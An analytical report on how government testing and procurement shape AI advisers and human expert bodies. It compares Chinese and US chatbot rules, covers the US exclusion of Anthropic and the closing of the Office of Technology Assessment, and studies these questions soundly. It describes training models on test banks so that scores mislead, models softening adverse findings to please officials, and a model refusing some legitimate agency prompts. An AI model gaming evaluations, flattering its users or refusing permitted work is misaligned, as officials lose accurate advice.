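Developers who know how a government will test a model can train it to pass, so a rule about which systems people may use also changes how developers build them. The Standardization Administration of China tells companies to treat the safety of generated content as one of the main measures of quality during training. For example, it suggests that they build a bank of questions likely to provoke risky answers, use it to "optimize the model" and then test the model again.

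Companies cannot reach the 90% pass rate by adding a filter, because the rate applies to what the model produces before any other processing. The model itself therefore has to meet the political criteria. These criteria also restrict its training data. Companies may not collect data from a source if more than 5% of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, which includes all eight risks under socialist core values. A foreign news site that often criticises the Chinese government could fail that check even if its reporting was accurate.

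Training a chatbot on test questions can make its score misleading. For example, a chatbot might give acceptable answers to 84% of a 2,000-question bank. After its developer trains it on the 320 questions it failed, it might score 97% on that bank but only 88% on questions it has never seen. It would then pass a test that used the old bank but fail one that used a new bank. Monthly updates to the bank reduce this problem if the new questions differ from the old ones. The standard describes the bank for improving the model separately from the bank for assessing it, but contains no instruction to keep the questions in one out of the other.

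The Department of Energy's clause creates a similar target. Contractors know at least what kind of test they face, and the department lists "additional training or tuning" among the ways to correct repeated inaccuracies. This could be entirely beneficial, because if the questions have well-established answers, training towards them will probably make the model more accurate.

GSA's March draft instead let the government keep its questions secret, which prevents vendors from memorising them. But it also allowed officials to share the results with vendors so that they could fix problems. A vendor that learns only that its model produced too much "unsolicited ideological content" has to guess what the officials consider ideological, which can encourage it to study their politics. Prendergast's worker faced the same temptation once he had a hint of his boss's opinion.

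The U.S. and Chinese rules may also affect other users differently. GSA's draft called for testing each system as configured for government users, so a vendor could change the instructions in its federal product without changing its commercial one. If a Chinese developer changes the model itself, the changes reach everyone who uses that model, including companies that run it privately and that the Interim Measures would not cover.

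For that reason, a difference between Chinese and foreign chatbots' political answers does not by itself measure the effect of the release tests. The texts a model learned from, its later training and the filters on the finished service can all contribute. Researchers could avoid the filters by running a downloadable model on their own computers. They could then compare versions of the model from before and after its safety training to see how much that training changed its answers.

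### Who decides whether an answer is acceptable

On paper, the American rules reward accuracy, and the Energy Department also asks for even-handedness in its version. Whether they reward these qualities in practice depends on how models are tested. The budget office and the Energy Department both mention one method, the prompt pair, in which an evaluator asks two versions of a question that differ only in their politics. For example, she might request a speech praising a Democratic senator and another praising a Republican. A neutral model should put the same effort into both.

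Prompt pairs work less well on questions of fact. If one party's claim about unemployment is right and the other's is wrong, an accurate model will agree with one and correct the other, and a crude test would mark it as biased. Under these rules, someone working for the vendor or the government decides which pairs deserve equal treatment. Either might prefer a model that takes a position between the two parties' claims, which would look neutral but give officials worse advice.

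No independent body has to review the agencies' judgements. A vendor can challenge a contract termination in court, where a judge can examine whether the vendor broke the terms. GSA's October clause weakens this protection by letting the government suspend a model without showing a breach. An agency head who disliked a model's accurate forecasts could stop using it without giving a reason.

The Chinese rules reward agreement with those in power more directly. The ban on harming the national image has no exception for true statements. If a user asks why a state project failed, an accurate answer might break the rule, while a vaguer one would not. On other subjects, including most questions in science, medicine and business, the rules let developers compete on accuracy and sometimes push them to be accurate.

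Companies in China do much of the testing themselves. The standard can also guide outside evaluators and the authorities, but it does not require an assessor independent of both the company and the state. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, whose products the standard covers, helped draft it, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Users can complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but if a chatbot avoided a truth that embarrasses the government, they would be complaining to that same government.

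Chinese authorities may enforce the Standardization Administration of China's document less strictly than it is written. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University research group that published a translation, questions how far they can enforce the stricter parts when competition is fierce and companies release new models so quickly.

The two governments' rules also cover different users. China's rules apply to AI systems that serve the public, so a Chinese company could in principle keep a franker adviser for its own managers if it could find or train one. The American rules apply to systems that advise officials, not to the public's chatbots. American citizens therefore have much more freedom to choose an adviser, but the American rules more directly affect what officials hear about the government's own policies.

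## The US government's exclusion of Anthropic's models

Under the federal purchasing rules, agencies judge a model by its answers, but the US government cut off Anthropic in 2026 after a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use its Claude models for every lawful purpose. The public record gives little reason to think that Claude's advice was the reason for the cutoff, but other suppliers may have learned from the case to be more agreeable.

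### Two limits on the military's use of Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

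In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

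Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

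The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He promised a move to "a better and more patriotic service". On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

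### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to file in two courts because Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, review designations under the newer law, passed in 2018.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 26 | Lin blocks Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under the older law |
| April 8 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
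| August 27 | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| September 3 | The Pentagon states that Anthropic is still a supply-chain risk |
| September 25 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |
| October 13 | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

In April, the judges left the designation in place and agreed to hear the case quickly, but did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

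The Pentagon could keep its supply chain risk label on Anthropic after losing in court in August because Lin's ruling had not covered the designation under the 2018 law. "Anthropic is still a designated Supply Chain Risk," Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a week later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026).

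The two courts' final rulings are partly compatible. The older law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no reason to suspect Anthropic of planning that. Two of the three appeals judges read the 2018 law as broader. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that they applied it to anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing what the government needs, even with good intentions. They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law, but they disagreed with her finding that the government was punishing Anthropic for public criticism. They found that it was responding to a refused contract term.

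As of November 20, the full court had not yet decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### The argument over a supplier's veto

The government's main argument is that officials who answer to the public should decide how the military fights. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that it can't become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

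Michael gave two examples of what such a veto might involve. He said Anthropic had told officials in December that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the exclusion, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

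Anthropic replied that it could not switch off or alter a model that the military had already installed. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. The appeals judges took this risk seriously, reasoning that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't keep using AI systems "trapped in amber". Lin was less worried, because the military tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also noted that many other technology vendors could tamper with an update.

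Anthropic's case rests largely on how the government behaved. In his four-page memo, the only analysis supporting the designation under the older law, Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He finished it three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who feared sabotage would have had little reason to keep negotiating.

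Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the appeals judges' reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had hired it and tried to expand the relationship. Talks also continued after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term.

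The timing can't settle the disagreement, because Amodei's statement of February 26 was both a refusal and a public criticism. The breadth of the government's response is better evidence of retaliation. Anthropic's refusal of a military contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop too. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

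Lin stressed that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Her March injunction did not require it to use Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government answered that ending its own use would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. The appeals judges accepted that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to examining every contractor's use of Claude. Lin, however, thought ordinary purchasing rules could deal with subcontractors.

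Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the government could still choose a more agreeable supplier, because courts can limit how harshly officials punish a company they dislike but rarely require them to keep taking its advice.

### Whether Claude's advice played a part

A supplier's refusal to permit a use is different from a model's disagreement with its user. If a general asks Claude whether his plan to resupply a base will work, Claude might reply that the trucks will run out of fuel. That advice would be unwelcome, but Anthropic's two limits would not affect it. A supplier could set or omit such limits regardless of how readily its model agrees with users.

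The court record contains almost no complaints about Claude's answers. Anthropic's head of public sector work stated that, apart from the dispute over limits, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance, and Lin treated this as undisputed. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited one problem, from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and nothing in the record suggests the agency was unhappy with the result. In that case, too, the problem was that Claude declined to answer, not that it gave an answer officials disliked.

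The government came closer to complaining about advice when it described what Anthropic might do in future. Michael's memo warned of "hidden biases", and the government's lawyers argued that the company might secretly change a model to reflect "its moral and policy judgments". A biased model could give officials bad advice, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the military's work or planned to. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies to every large language model, including any that might replace Claude.

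Trump called Anthropic a "woke" company, using a word from the title of his 2025 order on biased models. His dislike of its politics may have contributed to his decision to exclude its models. But his post complained about the company's terms of service, not about anything Claude had written.

The military would probably not publish an example of Claude criticising a secret plan, so the lack of public complaints doesn't prove there were none. But the government needed reasons to distrust Anthropic, and its lawyers kept bringing up a minor problem at a health agency. If officials had collected examples of Claude giving slanted advice, the lawyers would have had a strong incentive to use whatever they could disclose.

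Anthropic itself gave the Pentagon unwelcome advice. Amodei wrote in January that the company's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". A sensible customer wants to know when a product isn't ready for a dangerous job, and the Pentagon listened to these warnings for months and kept negotiating. This suggests that it did not object to the warnings alone. Unlike a warning, a contractual ban takes the decision away from the customer.

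The exclusion could still change how agreeable the government's advisers are on average. The four AI advisers in the earlier example initially soften an average of 25% of adverse findings. If a government excluded the bluntest over contract terms, the average would rise to 30%. If it excluded the softest, the average would fall to 20%. A rule about contract terms would consistently favour agreeable advisers only if the suppliers that accept every term also tend to build more agreeable models. This is plausible because a company that is eager to please officials in negotiations may also want its model to please them. Neither court had reason to examine whether such a tendency exists.

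### What other suppliers could learn

Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so Anthropic's competitors faced the same demand. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was a rival that had just won military business. His complaint also implies that OpenAI had negotiated at least some protections.

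Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, described the choice that Anthropic's replacement would face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at deception and sabotage, not at a supplier that openly enforced its terms. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for computer and communications companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision had increased contractors' uncertainty.

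There is good evidence that the exclusion frightened other companies. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, although that agency has no role in warfare. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. A supplier deciding whether to insist on a limit of its own would have to consider losing much more than one military contract.

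There is less evidence that suppliers changed their behaviour. Lin's ruling describes contractors reconsidering their use of Claude but names no AI developer that loosened its terms because of the case. Even if developers did loosen their terms, their models would not necessarily become more agreeable, because a developer could drop every restriction on use and still train its models to correct officials' mistakes.

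Fear of speaking publicly may threaten good advice more directly. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology's risks. Officials depend on such people to explain where models fail. If Lin is right about the government's motives, a cautious company would learn to keep its criticism private, whereas on the appeals judges' view it could criticise the government freely as long as it signed the contract.

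### Agencies that kept using Anthropic's models

Many agencies dropped Claude within days of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access immediately, and a State Department message told staff "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Because these agencies were obeying the president, their decisions are not evidence of whether their employees found Claude useful, and employees' satisfaction did little to keep it in use.

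According to National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, the administration let government employees and contractors continue using Claude after Lin's March injunction. Some may have kept it because it worked well, and others because replacing it would have taken time.

The government's interest in Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, is stronger evidence that performance mattered. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would make Mythos available for defensive cybersecurity. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on it. Around the same time, news reports cited by Lin said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying the model. The Office of Management and Budget was also preparing rules that would let other agencies use it.

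Officials still disagreed about the company months later. Michael reaffirmed the label in September despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration was "not entirely aligned" on Anthropic. Huamani (2026) noted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the D.C. Circuit's ruling later that month let the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems.

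The case of Mythos suggests that a very capable model can win back customers whose leaders have condemned its maker. But a model's worth is easy to prove in security work, because engineers can check whether a flaw it reports is real. It would be harder to prove the worth of a model that warned a general against his plan, since he might cancel the operation and never learn whether the warning was right.

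## The closing of the Office of Technology Assessment

The Pentagon could still buy AI models from other companies after it dropped Anthropic, but when the US Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, it lost an adviser that had no close substitute. The debates and votes of that year suggest that the office closed because most members of Congress had little reason to fight for it. Some of its admirers think Republicans closed it for telling them things they did not want to hear, but the record fits that explanation less well.

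### How the office worked

Congress created OTA in 1972, mainly because its members were tired of relying on the president's experts. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes a senator's 1963 complaint that committees often had to judge a programme on the testimony of the scientists who had thought of it and would spend the money. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party. The board appointed the director and could dismiss him.

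By 1995, OTA cost about $22 million a year. Congress capped its staff at 143, and contractors brought the total to nearly 200. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* puts OTA's lifetime output at about 750 reports and papers. A typical study cost around half a million dollars and took 18 to 24 months, according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*.

Committee chairs requested most studies, with the agreement of the committee's senior member from the other party, and OTA's board had to approve each one. The analysts then consulted outsiders who disagreed with one another. For a 1993 study of the drug industry, they brought together activists, economists and drug company officials. The final report usually set out several options, with arguments for and against each, and recommended none of them. One leading congressman complained that he needed "clear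 strategic advice" instead.

OTA did reach firm conclusions about facts. In 1983, its analysts reviewed the research on polygraphs and found no scientific basis for using them to screen staff. In 1988, partly because of that review, Congress strictly limited employers' use of polygraphs.

The office had been less independent in its early years, when board members placed their own aides on its staff. In 1977, a Republican quit the board, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy, its Democratic chairman, had turned it into a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to take over. Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor who became director after the dispute, stopped board members from choosing staff, even though one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget. John Gibbons, who succeeded him in 1979, kept the office out of most political fights. By 1991, members of both parties considered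 it highly credible, according to research by two think tanks, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

### How Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut spending. They began with Congress's own $2.4 billion budget, which they wanted to cut by $200 million. Senator Connie Mack, who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for that budget, planned to end OTA's funding, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics.

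The House version of the spending bill also left OTA out. Vic Fazio, a California Democrat, proposed restoring the money. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who had long served on OTA's board, suggested instead cutting its budget to $15 million and moving it into the Congressional Research Service. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House chose Houghton's version over Fazio's but then rejected it by a single vote. Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders agreed to hold the vote again, and the House voted to keep OTA.

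| Date in 1995 | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| June 21 | House considers replacing Fazio's plan with Houghton's | Accepted, 228–201 |
| June 21 | House considers adding Houghton's plan to the bill | Rejected, 213–214 |
| June 22 | House votes again on Houghton's plan | Accepted, 220–204 |
| July 20 | Senate considers keeping OTA's functions for $15 million | Rejected, 54–45 |
| July 27 | Negotiators from both houses settle the final bill | OTA to close |

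The House negotiators accepted the Senate's position, and OTA closed at the end of September. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it still legally exists, but it has no money or staff.

### The quarrel over missile defence

The popular explanation for OTA's closing begins with the Strategic Defense Initiative, Ronald Reagan's 1983 plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. In April 1984, OTA published a paper on shooting down missiles with lasers and other beam weapons in space. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, wrote it under contract. He called the chance that such a shield would work as advertised "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it.

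The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly to the paper. It was easy to attack because OTA had published it without the usual panel of outside advisers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan and of disclosing sensitive information, although it also praised the office's quality controls. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper, and they told him not to withdraw it. Heritage considered the analysts unsympathetic to missile defence.

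A second OTA report, in 1985, was more thorough and balanced but still gave supporters little reason for hope. In 1988, OTA's analysts concluded in a third report that the system would at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Democrats used that finding to argue for scaling back the programme. The same year, Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted".

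Some Republicans held a lasting grudge against OTA. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked there, said its prominent work on subjects such as missile defence was part of the reason it got into trouble (Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). The New Atlantis reported that many leading Republicans thought the office too liberal to keep funding, though they rarely admitted this in public. A few conservatives had tried to end its funding in 1993, before their party controlled Congress.

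These critics accused OTA of being an agreeable adviser to Democrats. Some former employees estimated that 80 to 90% of the staff were Democrats. One said that analysts who disliked an idea would find every valid technical objection to it but miss the reasons it might work. In 1993, Gibbons became President Clinton's science adviser and took several senior colleagues with him. If the critics were right, Congress closed an agreeable adviser after the party it agreed with lost power. But OTA's reports on deregulation had annoyed Democrats, and the staff's political views don't show that Carter was wrong about lasers.

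The United States never built Reagan's shield, which is consistent with OTA's conclusions. But OTA's reports helped opponents reduce the programme, so nobody learned what it would have achieved with full funding. Similarly, a bank that refuses a loan after a warning has difficulty judging its adviser because it can't learn whether the borrower would have repaid.

### A small and visible cut

The Republicans who led the effort to close OTA gave other reasons. At a hearing in May, described in AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), Mack praised the office's work and denied finding fault with it. Ron Packard, who was in charge of the House bill, admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Politicians can praise an office they resent, so these statements are only modest evidence of their motives.

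Mack and Packard argued that other bodies could do OTA's work. Mack also objected that OTA studied subjects with little connection to technology, such as how to estimate national health spending. Other critics thought OTA was too slow. A member of the House serves for two years, so a 24-month study requested on her first day would arrive as her term ended. Former staff replied that OTA mostly dealt with slow-moving problems, which one of them compared to termites in the basement.

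The complaint that OTA was slow was fair, but the complaint that it duplicated other agencies' work was weak. The Congressional Research Service usually answered questions within days or weeks, while the General Accounting Office (GAO), now called the Government Accountability Office, mainly audited government programmes. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned that absorbing OTA would "substantially harm" the research service. But the duplication argument predated the Republicans' grievance over missiles. Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, had raised it in 1979, before Reagan became president.

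Closing OTA saved about $1 in every $68,000 the federal government spent. According to the Congressional Record (1995), Packard called the bill important "in a symbolic sense", because Congress was applying to itself the restraint it wanted from the rest of the government. The same bill ended a subsidy for flags flown over the Capitol and closed the funds that supported the House barber and beauty shops. GAO, whose budget was about 20 times as large as OTA's, faced a 25% cut over two years. That would save far more money than closing OTA, but the closure let Republicans say they had abolished an entire agency.

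Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, spoke in OTA's favour. This suggests that the missile reports were not the main reason for its closing, since Republicans who worked on defence would then have been among its firmest opponents. Senator Orrin Hatch also spoke in its favour, though he had reason to resent the office after clashing with Peterson in the 1970s over a proposed study of population growth that mentioned contraception. AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported that Hatch co-sponsored the attempt to save it.

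### Few enemies and few defenders

Congress seldom closes an agency, because the people who benefit from one usually fight for it. Bimber (1998) argued in *The Death of an Agency* that Republicans chose to close OTA because it had a tiny budget, little public visibility and no constituency. They wanted to look careful with money, but powerful interests protected larger parts of the government.

OTA's neutrality helps explain why it had no such protection. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* uses OTA to study how an institution's structure affects its experts' strategies. OTA answered to both parties, so siding with either was dangerous. Cato Unbound draws on Bimber's work to argue that OTA made few enemies by refusing to endorse proposals, but also gained no group that would defend it. Kunkle warned in 1995 that an office that avoided controversy might become invisible.

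It is doubtful that a less neutral OTA would have survived with one party's support, a possibility Cato Unbound also raises. In the 1980s, the Democrats would have been the more useful ally because they controlled the House, but they lost power in 1994, and an openly Democratic office would have been an even easier target. Neutrality also served OTA well for about 16 years, until saving the office meant taking money from something else. Mack told senators that their rescue plan would cost GAO another $7 million, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

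Most members of Congress also had no direct experience of OTA, which worked largely for committee chairs. The many new members elected in 1994 hardly knew it existed. GPT-4o's users, by contrast, knew the model firsthand when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, and they complained until the company brought it back.

The record therefore supports Bimber's account better than the popular one. The missile reports probably left OTA with fewer Republican defenders, but they don't explain why Congress acted in 1995. That year, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small body that advises on how federal agencies should work and had played no part in the missile dispute. A shortage of defenders may be enough to explain both closures. Congress revived the conference in 2009 but has never revived OTA, perhaps because of Republican distrust.

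An institution can lose a candid adviser in this way even if nobody sets out to punish candour. Suppose ten projects each have the support of ten different legislators, and half the projects are bad. An adviser that identifies the bad ones makes enemies of the 50 legislators who support them. The other 50 are pleased but feel little gratitude, because they already believed in their projects. An adviser that praises all ten projects gives all 100 legislators a reason to keep it. One that lists pros and cons without reaching a conclusion offends nobody, but nobody will give anything up to save it. If money runs short, the adviser that praised everything has the best chance of surviving.

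The public gains from candid advice, but each person's gain may be too small to notice. In 1994, OTA reviewed a plan to buy more than $1 billion of computers and network equipment for the Social Security Administration, and Congress used the options OTA proposed to save several hundred million dollars. Saving $300 million is worth little more than $1 to each American, too little to make many people write to their senator about OTA.

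Legislators can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Mack complained that OTA had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator and one of the biggest technology projects Congress had considered. Senator Ernest Hollings replied that OTA had to wait for committees to ask, and that the chairmen already favoured the project and "did not want that study". If Hollings was right, the committees were responsible for the missing study that Mack blamed on OTA.

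### What replaced OTA

After OTA closed, Congress at first asked for more studies from the National Academies, a group of private scientific bodies that advise the government, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. The Academies usually look for a consensus and recommend a course of action, whereas OTA reported disagreements and left the choice to Congress. They also do most of their government work for federal agencies, so they are less independent of the executive branch than OTA was.

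GAO has come closest to replacing OTA. It began with a trial study of fingerprint and other identity checks at the border, published in 2002, and had produced 16 technology assessments by April 2020, whereas OTA published 51 reports in 1994 alone. In 2019, GAO set up a science and technology team, which started with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140. Between 2019 and September 2025, it published nearly 40 assessments, along with short explainers on subjects such as AI agents. Critics still doubt that an auditing agency, which mostly examines what has already happened, is the right place to study future technology.

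Being part of a larger agency has not made the team safe. Duffany reports that a 2025 House Republican spending bill would have cut GAO's budget by 49%. GAO's head warned that if the cut forced him to shrink the staff by 63%, he would have to reduce investment in science and technology.

Supporters have tried repeatedly to bring back OTA or create something like it. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, led the early attempts, including one that AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004) describes. A 2018 vote on another attempt split largely along party lines, according to Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn’t Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018).

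| Year | Proposal in the House | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Give Congress some of OTA's former capabilities | Rejected, 115–252 |
| 2017 | Restart OTA | Rejected, 191–236 |
| 2018 | Restart OTA with $2.5 million | Rejected, 195–217 |
| 2019 | Restart OTA with $6 million | Passed by the House but left out of the final law |

Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* (2020) describes how the missile quarrel came up again during the 2019 attempt, when a Republican congressman repeated the Heritage Foundation's 1984 accusations at a hearing. In the end, Congress gave GAO an extra $40 million, part of it for science staff. A review Congress commissioned also favoured strengthening existing agencies. One of the reviewers, Michael McCord, explained that after 25 years without OTA, it was unclear whether Congress would keep supporting a new one.

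Support in the House has since shrunk. A bill to revive and rename the office had 51 co-sponsors in the Congress of 2019–20, 31 in the next and 11 in the one after. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart OTA, and later that year supporters planned to reintroduce the bill.

OTA's design has lasted longer abroad. Several European countries set up technology assessment offices modelled on it, and the British and German parliaments still have theirs. Some European offices also ask groups of ordinary citizens to discuss new technologies, something critics thought OTA did too little. These discussions may win the offices supporters outside parliament, but European parliaments differ from Congress in so many ways that it is hard to tell whether the discussions have helped the offices survive.

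## Scientific advisers dismissed or silenced after unwelcome findings

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) mainly because few members had reason to defend it. Four other advisers or advisory bodies, in the United States, Britain and Canada, lost their posts or funding after saying things their governments did not want to hear. In some cases a leader openly objected to what the adviser had said, but in others the motive is still disputed.

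### Nixon's science advisers

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), a group of outside scientists, advised American presidents from Eisenhower to Nixon. According to *Advice and Dissent*, a 1970s book about scientists in politics, federal agencies tend to recommend their own projects, and PSAC gave the White House a second opinion.

In 1969, Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner meant to fly faster than sound. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the same book, describes the results. Government officials reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic boom intolerable. A panel of outside experts under Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist and PSAC member, recommended that the government withdraw its support. Nixon went ahead anyway and kept Garwin's report secret.

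Congressional committees later invited Garwin to testify, and he told them that the SST would make as much noise at an airport as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and lobbied individual members. Congress ended the programme in 1971, after the government had spent nearly $1 billion on it. Other former PSAC members and consultants testified against Safeguard, Nixon's planned defence against nuclear missiles.

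PSAC held its last meeting in autumn 1972 and was supposed to discuss how to improve its relations with the president. Guyford Stever, who ran the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the members coming out. "We've been fired," the physicist Luis Alvarez told him, according to Stever's *In War and Peace* (2002). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017), Nixon accepted the members' routine resignations and appointed nobody to replace them. In January 1973 he also announced the end of the White House science office.

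Nixon told Congress in *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1973* that he was closing the science office and a space council because he wanted a smaller White House staff and thought the agencies now had enough expertise of their own. He said the closures would save more than $2 million a year and that he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on weapons. He did not mention PSAC, but relying on the department to assess its own weapons removed the kind of second opinion PSAC had provided.

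The Federation of American Scientists blamed the abolition of the President's Science Advisory Committee on its members' candour. The federation said in Physics Today's *White House science advice rerouted through new channels* that the members had been "calling the shots as they see them". Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, writes more cautiously that his report on the supersonic transport "may have contributed" to the abolition.

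Stever thinks it is too simple to blame only the quarrel over missile defence. Since Kennedy's time, the National Security Council had taken over much of the military work on which the science advisers had built their reputation. The advisers had moved into subjects such as food and the environment, where technical analysis settled fewer questions. Lyndon Johnson had also begun to lose confidence in them during the Vietnam War. But when Stever told Nixon's aides that the president still needed something like PSAC, they refused, and he recalls that its name was "anathema to the White House", a hostility that a wish to save money does not explain.

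Stever became science adviser while keeping his old job, and at first he reported to the president through the treasury secretary, George Shultz. One former PSAC member told Physics Today that reporting through Shultz might work better, because Shultz had more direct responsibility for civilian research. But in an August 1974 letter (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974), the president of the National Academy of Sciences told the new administration that most informed people considered the arrangements insufficient.

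In 1976 Congress created a new White House science office by law, so a president could no longer abolish it alone. A president can still leave it without a director, and President Trump had not named one as of August 2017.

### The chairman of Britain's drugs council

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs advises British ministers on how to classify illegal drugs. In the late 2000s, against the council's advice, the government moved cannabis from class C to the more serious class B and increased the penalties for possessing and selling it. The council's chairman, the psychopharmacologist David Nutt, kept criticising that decision. In a lecture at King's College London, he described psychosis as a "relatively small risk" for cannabis smokers. *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary* (Corbyn, 2009) reports that he also said people who wanted a lower classification for ecstasy had "won the intellectual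 argument".

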